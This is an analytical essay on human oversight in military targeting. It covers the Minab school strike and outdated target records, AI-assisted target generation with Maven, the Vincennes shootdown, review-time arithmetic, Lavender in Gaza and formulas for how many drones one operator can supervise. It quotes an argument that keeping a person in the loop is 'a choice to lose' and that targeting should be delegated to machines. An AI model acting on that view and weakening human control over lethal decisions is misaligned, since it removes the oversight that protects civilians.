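Profiles of people are much harder to write than profiles of missiles. "Military-aged male", the term American forces used in Uruzgan, describes a large part of any civilian population. Adding features such as travelling in a group at night narrows the profile, but villagers do that too. An analyst can use such a profile to decide where to look, but it is too weak to identify a target.

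### Old records and the Minab school

A building does not move or answer a radio query, so planners often know it mainly through a database record. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the compound of the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The investigative outlet Drop Site News counted at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). Bloomberg reports that at least 123 children died.

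The building had once belonged to an adjacent military base. According to Just Security, it was separated from the base between 2013 and 2016, when a fence was put up, watchtowers were removed and three public entrances were opened. The school painted a sports field on the asphalt and decorated its walls in blue and pink. It also had a website, according to the Reuters article *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplies the American military with target data, still listed the building as part of the base.

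An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool with no link to the official target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* attributes this to the Los Angeles Times. The database dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the record.

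In March The New York Times (2026) reported that, according to the preliminary findings of the American military's investigation, officers at US Central Command had created the coordinates from the agency's outdated data. The Washington Post (2026) confirmed with two sources that the investigation pointed to an American strike, as did NPR later. The Pentagon has not publicly accepted responsibility. Its report had been nearly complete for months, but officials planned to hold it until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

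Even so, the evidence that the data was outdated is strong. Several news organisations heard the same account from their own sources, and anyone can compare that account with commercial satellite images.

NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* summarises a New York Times report that the targeting officials used seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school. But the NDTV article also describes commercial images in which the dividing walls were complete by 2017 and a football pitch was visible in 2018, so images from 2019 should have shown both. Either the officials' images were older or less clear than reported, or they showed the school and nobody recognised it. Newer images would solve the first problem but not necessarily the second.

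Three sources told CNN that the platform for developing targets contained repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that officials ignored these warnings for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike* (2026). If they are right, the system displayed the age of the data but let people proceed without checking it. It is also unclear whether Central Command used target vetting, an optional process that tests the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official said that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

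A United Nations fact-finding mission gave a partly different account in September. According to Reuters' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission concluded that the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and had failed to verify it. This suggests a more recent reason for the strike than an old database entry. But the mission also found that American forces had failed to update their targeting intelligence and confirm that the building was a military objective, so the two accounts agree that a check was missed. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the law of war requires.

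### What is alleged about AI at Minab

Central Command used the Maven Smart System during the campaign. According to earlier reports relayed by The Decoder, Maven included Claude, a language model from the American company Anthropic, which suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Bloomberg, citing current and former officials, reported that Pentagon investigators found over-reliance on AI among the causes of the Minab strike, along with flawed intelligence and outdated images. The investigators' own words have not been published.

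Other unnamed sources blamed people. In Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, military experts said that the compound had probably come from a target list the United States had compiled over decades, and that human reviewers would normally have checked it in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Despite its title, The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* says that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school.

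The public evidence does not show whether Maven proposed the school, moved it up a list that staff had already made, or only displayed it. "Over-reliance" could describe any of these. It could also mean that commanders expected software to replace reviewers, or could not keep up with the pace of strikes, a possibility former officials raise in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). NDTV's headline, which attributes the strike to an AI "kill chain", therefore goes further than the reporting supports.

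The outdated record would also have misled staff working on paper, and software might have caught the error. Experts cited by Semafor said that reviewers who noticed something odd could have asked for computer vision to compare satellite images, though it is unclear whether anyone did. Some targeting experts want an automatic check against public services such as Google Maps that would send any mismatch to a person. Even a simple check of this kind could have found the school.

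Another explanation is institutional. ProPublica describes how, before the war, the Pentagon under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismantled its programme to reduce civilian harm. Lawfare argues that the strike seems to be the kind of mistake such work aimed to prevent, but it also criticises how the military used AI. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, said that there was no excuse for failing to verify intelligence, and that targeting had withered as a career over two decades. These explanations are compatible with Bloomberg's, because a headquarters with fewer skilled reviewers has more reason to rely on its software.

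### Setting an age limit for each record

How long a record stays reliable depends on what it describes. A runway rarely moves, but the use of a building can change in months and a vehicle's position changes in minutes. Each kind of record therefore needs its own age limit, counted from the last time someone observed the object, not from the last edit or review. At Minab, reviewers could check the record repeatedly without looking at the building.

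The system must also act when a target's record passes the age limit. A yellow warning that a hurried officer can click away is weak protection, if CNN's sources are right. Removing the target from the strike list until an analyst compares it with a current image would protect civilians better, but it would delay some strikes. At the start of a war, thousands of records might expire at once, and the enemy would benefit while analysts worked through them.

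Commanders can reduce that cost by checking fixed targets in peacetime, starting with those near homes, schools and hospitals. Lack of time is a weak reason for not having checked a site that has been on a list for years. Commanders can also let a senior officer override the limit for an urgent target, provided the officer gives a reason and signs for it.

### Filtering the display

A display that showed every radar return would be useless, so some filtering is necessary. Weather clutter and duplicate tracks are good candidates for removal. The crew should still be able to see how many tracks the filter has hidden and restore them. Tracks of friendly and civilian aircraft should normally stay on the screen even though they need no action, because they help the crew recognise when a doubtful track is following an ordinary route.

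Designers should be most reluctant to filter out disagreement between sources. If one source labels an object a military building and another labels it a school, a program that merges them into a single label must discard one. Keeping both takes more space and more of the operator's time, but the operator is there to handle such cases.

### Showing source and uncertainty

On 3 July 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* had most of the information they needed to identify Iran Air Flight 655. The airliner had left Bandar Abbas, an airfield that both airliners and military aircraft used, while the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats. The captain had only minutes to decide what the aircraft was. The crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter and wrongly reported that it was descending.

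The Navy's inquiry, under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, traced this second error to a military-type IFF reply, which probably came from another aircraft on the airfield at Bandar Abbas. The operator had pointed the IFF query there and did not move it as the airliner flew away, so the system was still picking up replies from the ground. Once someone had announced an F-14, others interpreted what they saw to fit that report. Fogarty wrote of "unconscious distortion of data" under stress. He judged that Aegis had worked as designed, but recommended changes that would let the large screens show an aircraft's altitude beside its symbol.

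The data-quality researchers Craig Fisher and Bruce Kingma described another possible cause in 2001. Aegis had changed the airliner's track number and given its old number to a distant American aircraft that was descending. Anyone who asked about the old number could have received accurate data about the American aircraft instead of the airliner. This may explain why the crew reported a descent, though stress could have produced the same mistake.

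Each of these errors involved data without its context. A label such as "F-14" should show its source and time, for example "one IFF reply, four minutes ago, from the direction of the airfield". The display should also show directly whether an aircraft is climbing or descending, and the system should not reuse a track number during an engagement.

Uncertainty is harder to show well. Many classifiers produce a match score, and a score of 95% is easily misread as a 95% chance that the track is hostile. In the invented example, an alarm had only a 16% chance of being real. "About 16 of every 100 alarms like this are real" is clearer, but that figure depends on an estimate of how many hostile tracks are present, which in war is often a guess. When the estimate is poor, the display should give a range or mark the track as unknown.

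### Experiments on showing the machine's reasoning

A display can also show why the machine recommends something. Joseph Mercado and colleagues tested this in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016). Participants directed several unmanned vehicles with help from a software agent that offered a first and a second choice of plan. Each participant completed eight missions with each of three displays. The simplest display showed the plans, the next added the agent's reasons, and the fullest added its projections and their uncertainty.

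The agent's first choice was wrong in three of every eight missions because it lacked outside information, such as the commander's intent. Participants became better at judging its recommendations as the display revealed more. Their trust also rose, but their workload and response time did not, whereas earlier studies had found that such displays took more time and effort to use.

Isabella Gegoff and colleagues (2023) used a similar task, in which participants chose an unmanned vehicle for each mission with advice from a machine. The advice was right 65% of the time for some participants and 90% for others. A more transparent display generally made decisions faster and more accurate, and people with the less reliable aid rejected good advice less often. But it did not stop people with the more reliable aid from accepting bad advice.

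This second result matters more for military use, because a system that was wrong a third of the time would probably never enter service. Operators mostly supervise machines that are nearly always right, and those are the machines whose displayed recommendations they are most likely to trust too much. Both experiments used simulated missions, with no battle going on around the participants.

Showing the operator a program's reasoning also does little when the underlying data is wrong. At Minab, a transparent program could have shown that the building was on the target list because the official database called it a military facility. That accurate explanation would have made the mistake look better supported. The operator would have needed to see the date of the last image and the analyst's note from 2019.

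### Protecting the feed from tampering

All of this assumes that the data comes from its apparent source. Coeckelbergh and Funk mention the American RQ-170 drone that Iran captured in December 2011. Iran claimed to have taken control of it, and an Iranian engineer said that false satellite-navigation signals had made it land. American officials blamed a malfunction, and the public evidence never settled the matter. Intercepting a feed can be easier than taking it over. In late 2008 American forces in Iraq found unencrypted video from Predator drones on a captured militant's laptop. Insurgents there had recorded it with cheap commercial software.

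Encryption prevents an enemy from reading a feed, and a digital signature shows whether anyone has altered it in transit. Neither helps when the sensor records a decoy or receives a false navigation signal. To detect this kind of deception, the system needs to compare sources that an enemy would have to deceive separately, such as satellite navigation and a drone's own motion sensors. If they disagree, the operator should see a clear warning rather than an average of the two.

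Databases need protection too, since an enemy or a careless employee could change a target profile without touching the weapon. Usually, only a few people can make changes, a second person must approve them, and the system records both the change and the approval. However, tight control can also block corrections. The analyst who noticed the Minab school had no effective way to change the official record. A reasonable compromise is to let any analyst suspend a target by raising a doubt, but let only a few people add or restore one. False doubts could then block real targets, so someone must be responsible for resolving them quickly.

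### Monitoring the operators themselves

A system can also monitor its operators and change the display when they seem overloaded. Such systems usually combine physiological measurements, such as heart rate or brain activity, with behavioural ones, such as response time. Rauffet (2021), in *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, used both kinds of data to classify operators' workload in a simulated surveillance task, and designed aids that respond to it.

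Glenn Wilson and Christopher Russell tested the idea with a simulated drone task in 2007. A neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, estimated each operator's workload from physiological signals during the task. Operators performed better when help arrived at moments of high workload than when it arrived at random or not at all. They improved most when the experimenters set the trigger for each person separately instead of using a group average. The comparison with random help suggests that the timing made a difference, not just the extra help. Combat is a harder case because heat, fear and movement also affect the signals, and a display that rearranges itself in the middle of an engagement could confuse the operator.

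Coeckelbergh and Funk ask whether monitoring makes personnel more responsible and effective, or makes the work unbearable for people already under pressure. They also worry that distant managers will base decisions on data that does not match what operators know from experience. They compare this with surveillance by the East German secret police, which they say harmed economic and technical efficiency. The comparison fits poorly with a crew that wears heart-rate sensors during a watch, and they offer no measurements of military operators.

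But their question is fair, because the same recording can be used to help an operator or as evidence against them. If a commander uses workload data to decide who is promoted, operators have a reason to hide strain, and the aid will receive worse data. A unit that wants the benefit should keep the readings inside the control station, delete them after the watch and let operators switch the aid off. Investigators would lose some information, but they can still learn a great deal from screen recordings.

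## Making time for a human decision

Even with the right data on the screen, an operator needs time to read it and think. An air-defence crew has little control over that time, which depends mostly on the speed of the incoming object and the range of the radar. A headquarters working through a list of buildings has much more control, because the buildings don't move and its commanders decide how many to strike each day. In both settings, planners can calculate beforehand how long a person will have to decide.

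### Seconds for an air-defence crew

Suppose a radar first detects an object at 60 km, and the battery must stop it by the time it is 15 km away. The software takes 8 seconds to classify the track, and an interceptor takes 20 seconds to reach its target. The crew's time to decide is the time the object takes to travel the 45 km in between, minus those 28 seconds. In general, it is (*D* − *d*) / *v* − *c* − *f*, where *D* is the distance at detection, *d* the distance at which the battery must stop the object, *v* its speed, *c* the classification time and *f* the interceptor's flight time.

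An object moving at 1 km per second covers 45 km in 45 seconds, which leaves the crew 17 seconds to decide. An object moving at 300 metres per second, about the speed of a fast jet, takes 150 seconds, which leaves the crew about two minutes.

The crew spends some of the 17 seconds noticing the alarm, reading the symbol and pressing a button. If that takes 7 seconds, they have 10 left to think, which is enough to look at a flight plan but not to consult a headquarters. More time helps only if the crew has something to check. The soldiers who shot down the Tornado had about a minute, but no direct link to their headquarters.

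By the same formula, automatic fire makes a difference against a single object only at speeds between about 1.2 and 1.6 km per second. A crew that needs at least 10 seconds can cope with slower objects. At higher speeds the crew has no time left, and even a battery that fires by itself will be too late.

If a salvo of four objects arrives at 1 km per second, the crew has about 4 seconds for each when judging them one after another. The crew could approve them as a group and keep the full 17 seconds, but it would then also shoot down any friendly aircraft in the group. At that speed, the crew also has no time to see whether the first interceptor has missed before firing another, since a second flight would take 20 more seconds. It would have to fire two at once.

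### Minutes for a reviewer

If software proposes 1,000 targets a day and 20 reviewers work 12 hours each, they have 240 hours between them, or 14.4 minutes per target. If two people must check each target, each of them has 7.2 minutes to do it.

These averages are optimistic because they assume that proposals arrive evenly and that reviewers never stop to eat, brief the next shift or wait for an image. If the reviewers work in two shifts of ten, and half the day's proposals arrive within four hours, a reviewer has only 4.8 minutes for each of those targets.

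A better approach is to start with how long a proper check takes. If it takes an hour, 20 reviewers each working 12 hours a day can handle 240 targets. A headquarters that wants to approve 1,000 a day needs 84 reviewers. If it doesn't have them, its staff will shorten the checks, even if no one orders them to.

An essay in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, applies similar arithmetic to the 2026 war with Iran. It divides 24 hours by the thousand strikes widely reported for the first day, which gives about 86 seconds per decision. This assumes that one person made every decision in turn. Ten officers working in parallel would have had more than 14 minutes for each decision. The calculation also leaves out any checking done before the war began. Nobody can treat 86 seconds as a measured review time without knowing how many people reviewed the strikes.

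### How much faster targeting has become

Most published figures on the speed of targeting come from officers or officials describing their own work. During the 2026 African Lion exercise in Morocco, staff used a platform from the American software company Palantir to choose a target on a mock battlefield hundreds of miles away. Lieutenant Colonel Ramon Leonguerrero said that such a decision "might have taken two or three hours" five years earlier, but "we did it in three minutes," according to CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026). A person approved the target and ordered an artillery unit to strike.

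This would make the process 40 to 60 times faster, but Leonguerrero was comparing one drill with his own estimate of past practice. He did not say how much of the three minutes the approving officer had. An exercise also leaves out some of the slowest work in a real strike, such as finding out whether a family lives in the building.

The US Air Force has run more formal comparisons in a series of experiments called DASH, which began in 2025. In one of them, people took about 16 minutes to write three plans, while software wrote ten in seconds. A general describing the results said that not all of the software's plans were workable. After a later experiment, the Air Force reported that 97% of the best program's plans were viable, compared with 48% of those written by people. The Air Force scored these tests itself, and comparing the best program with people in general favours the software.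 The times also exclude the time needed to judge the plans, which grows with the number of plans.

Real air campaigns still run on a slower cycle. A CSET study reports that deliberate planning of daily air sorties follows a decades-old 72-hour timeline and argues that AI tools offer a chance to revisit it. The main obstacle it found was access to data, much of which sits in individual units' slides and spreadsheets.

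The CSET study also reports that the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to do with 20 people what had required 2,000 in 2003. This comparison measures labour rather than time. It comes from a demonstration several years ago, though Tech Brew applies similar numbers to the Iran war. A team that small is much cheaper, but it has far fewer people who might notice that something is wrong.

### Maven in the Iran war

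American forces struck 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war, an average of 342 a day. Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* attributes the total to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, who also said that the campaign had used Maven. The Pentagon reported that classified use of Maven rose 89% from one month to the next. That figure measures how much people used the software, not how long they thought about each target.

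The better-known figure of 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours comes from The Washington Post, and writers have used it to mean different things. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) uses it for the number of targets American forces struck. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, describe it as the number Central Command generated and prioritised using Claude through Maven. The difference matters because a count of strikes leaves out the proposals that reviewers rejected. Kane and Chaudhry also cite a book's claim that Maven has raised the pace to 5,000 targets in a day. At that rate, the 20 reviewers in the invented example would have less than three minutes per target.

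Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI could turn processes that once took "hours and sometimes even days into seconds". He also said that humans would always make the final decisions, but he did not name a system, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026). The two statements are compatible because software can sort reports in seconds without shortening the decision that follows. A source familiar with Claude's military capabilities told CBS News that Claude's main task was sifting intelligence reports and that people still drove the targeting process.

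However, Maven also brings the later steps into the same program. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that once someone has selected an aircraft or other asset for the attack, the user can order the strike and then monitor its effects. This removes handovers between offices, which waste time but also give someone else a chance to ask a question.

None of these sources gives a review time for an actual strike in Iran. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators' time for review was "exceedingly small". Bloomberg's account of the unpublished Minab inquiry, which The New Indian Express relayed, listed compressed timelines among the failures.

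### Lavender and the 20-second review

The shortest reported review time comes from Gaza. In *Lavender*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, Abraham (2024) reported that the Israeli army had used an AI system of that name to mark tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects for assassination. According to the summary in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), one source said they normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. At that pace, one person could approve 180 targets an hour.

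The Israeli army told The Guardian that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and its procedures require a separate assessment of the expected military advantage and harm to civilians.

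The two accounts contradict each other about what Lavender is. They conflict less directly over review time, because the army gave no times in its reply, and an officer can break a directive or satisfy it with a very short check. The 20-second figure comes from one person's description of their own habit, not from a log, and excludes any time other people had already spent on the same target. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders cannot fully test such claims unless the army opens its systems to them.

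Some critics have nevertheless concluded that Lavender violates international humanitarian law. Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss an analysis that reached this conclusion in the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026). The army says its targeting follows that law.

The volume of targets is less disputed. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observes that the Israeli army does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. According to Tech Brew, the army's former chief of staff said that one AI system could generate around 100 targets a day, compared with about 50 a year previously. That is a 730-fold increase, though he was counting all the targets generated, not only correct ones. Fortune (2024) reports that the army had historically allowed assassinations only after a thorough assessment confirmed that the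 person was a senior Hamas operative. An army that allows more people to be targeted and generates targets this much faster must either find many more reviewers or spend much less time on each target.

### The argument for slowing down

The philosophers Coeckelbergh and Funk argue that speed can remove ethical and political judgement from war altogether. People need time between learning something and acting on it to judge whether the action is right. Automated attacks and counterattacks can happen in what Coeckelbergh and Funk call a "temporal microcosm", a span of time too short for human perception. They contrast high-speed computing, which puts events beyond people's reach, with the microscope, which gives people access to things too small to see.

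The political part of the argument starts from the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who described war as the continuation of politics by other means. His description assumes that leaders can still direct the war towards a purpose. Even after a nuclear launch, leaders would have minutes to decide on a counterstrike. If automated forces fight faster than anyone can follow, governments cannot decide during the fighting whether it still serves their aims. Coeckelbergh and Funk conclude that slowing down becomes a legal and ethical demand.

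Their premise fits cyberattacks that trigger automatic counterattacks, because nobody can intervene between the attack and the response. It fits air defence less well, because seventeen seconds, though too short for a political debate, may be long enough for an operator to recognise an airliner.

People set the pace for approving a target list and can change it. If an officer approves a building in 20 seconds, that is because someone wants a certain number of approvals, and the same headquarters could allow an hour. The duty to slow down is therefore easiest to defend in this case, where the philosophers' premise about machine time does not hold.

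The argument is also incomplete, since it does not settle who should slow down first. Coeckelbergh and Funk accept that a ban on very fast weapons might not work. They compare such weapons with high-speed share trading, where a forced pause has helped. On 6 May 2010, as automated selling drove down American share futures, the Chicago exchange's computers halted trading in them for five seconds, and prices then began to recover. But the exchange could stop every trader at once, whereas an army that pauses cannot be sure its enemy will too.

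### When delay costs lives

Military supporters of AI often describe war as a race to decide faster than the enemy. Major General Rupert Jones, a retired British officer, said that an enemy who decides faster will probably gain the momentum, even with imperfect decisions. Keith Dear of the technology company Fujitsu went further at the same event, according to Computer Weekly's *Military AI caught in tension between speed and control*. He called keeping a person in the loop as warfare speeds up "a choice to lose", and said it is unethical not to delegate to a machine that applies the law of war better than people do.

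Elke Schwarz, a political theorist on the same panel, pointed out that people are more likely to trust a machine's decision when they have less time to overrule it. If she is right, a very short approval step may be worse than none, because it lets everyone believe that a person has judged the target. Dear's condition is also hard to meet, because few armed forces could show that a machine outperforms their officers in real conditions, where the right answer may stay unknown for months.

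The case for speed is strongest when people are under attack. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* reports that Lieutenant General Michael Conley, head of Air Force Special Operations Command, credited an AI tool with cutting the time needed to warn aircrew of threats from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. According to Air Force Times' *AI tool has saved a lot of aircraft in Epic Fury* (2026), he said the command had data indicating that the tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" over 60 days. The claim rests on his account of internal data, but the mechanism is plausible. Here a faster machine warns the pilot earlier, which leaves the pilot more time to decide what to do.

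Delay can also let a target escape. CNA's *Iran is ending the dream of remote-controlled war* describes an American attempt to kill Osama bin Laden several years before September 2001, based on satellite-phone data about a camp he was expected to visit. By the time the missiles were fired, he had changed his plans, and he never came. A faster launch or a fresh check on where he was going might have helped.

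It is harder to show that faster targeting wins wars. According to O'Connor, Cooper had reportedly told Washington by July that the list of designated targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, but Iran was still attacking American forces in November. Feldstein thinks leaders confused speed and scale with victory. Exhausting most of the target list did not end the war, but this does not prove him right, because the war might have gone worse for the United States with slower targeting.

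The evidence that speed protects civilians is weak too. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) studied early American use of AI targeting in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced harm. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI which copies existing procedures could make the same errors faster. Faster targeting also means a mistaken rule can affect more targets before anyone learns what happened at the first.

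### Deciding in advance

Another reply to Coeckelbergh and Funk is that people can exercise judgement before the fighting starts. A commander does this by choosing where, when and against what a battery may fire by itself. If a missile then arrives, nobody has to make a panicked decision in 17 seconds, but a person has still made the ethical choice.

Setting limits in advance works for missiles because the danger they pose hardly changes. An object falling on a barracks at 1 km per second is equally dangerous on any day. The commander can foresee the main mistakes, including firing on an aircraft in the wrong place, and set the limits accordingly.

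Advance decisions work much less well for attacks on people. In an example from the War on the Rocks essay, intelligence has found an enemy commander in a compound, and a strike would be lawful. But he is also in talks with a faction that is secretly exploring a ceasefire, and a strike would almost certainly end them. He is about to leave, and nobody knows where he will go. In British doctrine, the legal adviser addresses whether forces could lawfully strike, and the policy adviser addresses whether they should. Rules written a month earlier can settle much of the legal question, but they could not have covered talks that began last week. On this point, Coeckelbergh and Funk are right that political judgement needs time close to the event.

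### Ways to gain time

The table changes one number at a time in the air-defence example.

| Change | Crew's time at 1 km/s | Crew's time at 300 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 seconds | 122 seconds |
| Detect the object at 90 km instead of 60 km | 47 seconds | 222 seconds |
| Classify it in 4 seconds instead of 8 | 21 seconds | 126 seconds |
| Cut the interceptor's flight from 20 seconds to 15 | 22 seconds | 127 seconds |
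| Stop the object at 10 km instead of 15 km | 22 seconds | 139 seconds |

Earlier detection gives the crew by far the most time. It is also expensive because it requires radars further forward or in the air, since the Earth's curvature hides low-flying objects from a distant ground radar. Data from long range is often poorer, and some of the extra seconds may pass before anyone can identify the object. Letting the object come closer before firing requires no extra equipment, but it leaves less time for a second shot, and wreckage may fall on the people the battery defends.

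Limiting the area and duration of automatic fire lets a commander make the decision earlier and reduces what can go wrong afterwards, but it doesn't give the crew more time. Suppose a stray friendly aircraft enters a sector once every ten hours on average. The chance that one enters during a 20-minute period of automatic fire is about 3%, compared with about 70% during a 12-hour watch. Permission to fire automatically should therefore expire by itself, so that a tired crew has to renew it rather than remember to cancel it. The drawback is that an attack may come just after it expires.

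Holding fire by default means that nothing happens if time runs out before a person decides. For a target list, this delay usually does little harm. A proposal that nobody has properly checked by the end of the shift goes back into the queue, and the building will usually still be there the next day. The protection fails if commanders judge reviewers by how many approvals they complete, because the quickest way to clear a queue is to approve everything in it. Commanders of a battery facing a missile cannot rely on this default alone and need to combine it with earlier detection or a narrow exception for automatic fire.

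Separate procedures for urgent and deliberate strikes make better use of the same reviewers. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 daily proposals in the earlier example are fixed sites that analysts fully checked before the war, and each needs only a five-minute comparison with a recent image. These comparisons take 75 of the 240 available hours. Reviewers can spend the remaining 165 hours on the 100 new targets, which allows 99 minutes for each instead of 14.4. The gain depends entirely on whether the earlier checks were good and recent images are available.

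Many targets in a large campaign suit the deliberate procedure. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the 13,000 targets included 1,450 in Iran's industrial base, most of which planners could have checked in peacetime. But a reviewer who spends 99 minutes on a mobile missile launcher is in effect choosing to let it escape.

If urgent targets have a separate procedure, staff under pressure will call everything urgent. A headquarters can guard against this by accepting only reasons that concern the target itself, such as a launcher preparing to fire, and not a daily quota or the opening hour of a campaign. It should also limit how many proposals the software may submit, so that reviewers have time to check each one properly.

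Software might speed up the review as well as the proposals. The War on the Rocks essay suggests using AI to test each recommendation against legal, ethical and strategic criteria and bring up relevant precedents. It acknowledges that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saved, and that software that sorts the options can determine which ones a commander sees. A headquarters could test whether reviewers catch more errors with this help, beginning with deliberate strikes, where a slow or mistaken check would do the least damage.

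## Setting how many systems one operator supervises

A headquarters can limit how many proposals its software sends to each reviewer. A drone unit makes a similar choice when it decides how many drones one operator supervises, but a drone in flight cannot always wait for its operator's attention. Armed forces have good reason to assign many drones to each operator, because they then have fewer people to train and pay, and fewer within range of enemy fire near the front. But if the number is too high, a drone may fly into danger or attack the wrong object while its operator is busy with another.

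### The fan-out formula

Suppose a drone can fly for 120 seconds before it needs help, and each intervention takes the operator 30 seconds. While that drone flies alone, the operator has time to help four others, and so can manage five in total. The number of vehicles one operator can manage is called the fan-out. It equals *NT* / *IT* + 1, where *NT* (neglect time) is how long a vehicle can be left alone and *IT* (interaction time) is how long each intervention takes.

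Neglect time ends when a vehicle's performance drops below a chosen level, so a commander who accepts worse performance gets a higher fan-out from the same drones. Flying them more slowly can also raise fan-out, because they take longer to reach the next point where they need instructions.

The formula comes from computer scientists at Brigham Young University in Utah. *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) divides the sum of the two times by the time for one interaction, which gives the same answer (150 / 30 = 5). *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) gives the formula in the form above and describes it as an upper bound on how many robots one operator can supervise when the robots are identical and work independently.

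Olsen and Wood's 2004 version of the formula, in *Fan-out*, divides the time a robot is active after a command by the interaction time. If a drone stops working while the operator deals with it, this version gives four drones instead of five, because it doesn't count the one being helped. A buyer comparing two suppliers' figures should ask which version each used.

Olsen and Wood also found that neglect times measured in advance were too long. They had put simulated robots in random places, given them random goals and timed how long each one made progress. But people using the robots stepped in earlier, either because they saw trouble ahead or did not trust the robot to get past an obstacle. If the operator in the example steps in after 75 seconds instead of 120, the fan-out drops from 5 to 3.5, so the operator can supervise only three drones.

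### Adding the time that vehicles wait

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, argued that the formula assumes vehicles never wait for the operator. They added a waiting time, *WT*, which makes fan-out *NT* / (*IT* + *WT*) + 1. A vehicle waits when the operator is busy with another one or has not noticed that it needs help. They count the time the operator needs to recall what a vehicle was doing as part of the interaction.

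Suppose each drone in the example waits 15 seconds for attention and the operator then needs 5 seconds to reorient. The interaction time rises to 35 seconds and the fan-out falls to 120 / (35 + 15) + 1 = 3.4. The operator can manage three drones rather than five.

The correction is rough because the formula already counts the time an operator spends working on one drone while another waits in a queue. Time lost because nobody noticed a problem is a clearer loss. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as an upper limit, not a prediction of how many vehicles a person can control.

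Twelve people, nine of them serving officers or officer cadets, took part in a test of the idea. Each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences, in one session with 7 unexpected changes of plan and another with 13. Each had one of four kinds of software support, from a plain table of times to a system that armed and fired by itself unless the participant vetoed it within 30 seconds.

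Waits caused by unnoticed problems averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for waits in a queue. In the busier session, including waiting times reduced the calculated fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on the software. The reduction was smallest for the system that fired unless the operator stopped it. Operators had the least to do by hand with that system, but they still overlooked drones that needed their attention.

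The worst results came from software that warned of busy periods ahead and suggested changes to the schedule. Participants using it became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and neglected the drones. Only three people used each kind of software, so the percentages are weak evidence about any particular design. The experimenters also inferred that participants who did nothing while a problem was waiting had not noticed it, but some may have been thinking. Still, the result is a good reason to include the work of using a planning aid when calculating how many vehicles an operator can handle.

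### Why the average misleads

The first calculation's limit of five drones per operator holds only if the drones need help one after another, at regular intervals. Real drones need help at irregular times. The table shows what happens when each drone needs help at a random moment, on average 120 seconds after its last intervention, and when interventions average 30 seconds but vary in length. It uses a standard queueing model and assumes that the operator notices every request immediately.

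| Drones | Share of time the operator is busy | Share of time at least one drone is waiting | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38% | 8% | 6 seconds |
| 3 | 55% | 21% | 14 seconds |
| 4 | 69% | 38% | 24 seconds |
| 5 | 80% | 55% | 37 seconds |

With five drones, at least one is waiting more than half the time, even though the operator is idle a fifth of the time. Whether that is acceptable depends on what a waiting drone does. One that circles over friendly ground uses a little fuel, while one that keeps flying towards a defended area may not survive 37 seconds. Several studies cited by Cummings and Mitchell found that operators perform significantly worse when they are busy more than 70% of the time. By that standard, four drones is already the limit here.

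The model is still too optimistic because it treats the drones' problems as unrelated. Jamming can cut off all five at once, and the last one then waits two minutes while the operator deals with the other four.

Averages are also a poor guide to mixed teams. Suppose an operator has two of these drones and a ground vehicle that needs 10 seconds of attention and can then be left alone for only 25 seconds. The average times give a fan-out of almost five, which suggests that the operator can easily supervise all three vehicles. But a single 30-second intervention with a drone leaves the ground vehicle alone for too long. Crandall and colleagues therefore check whether each vehicle can be left alone for as long as the operator needs to attend to the rest of the team.

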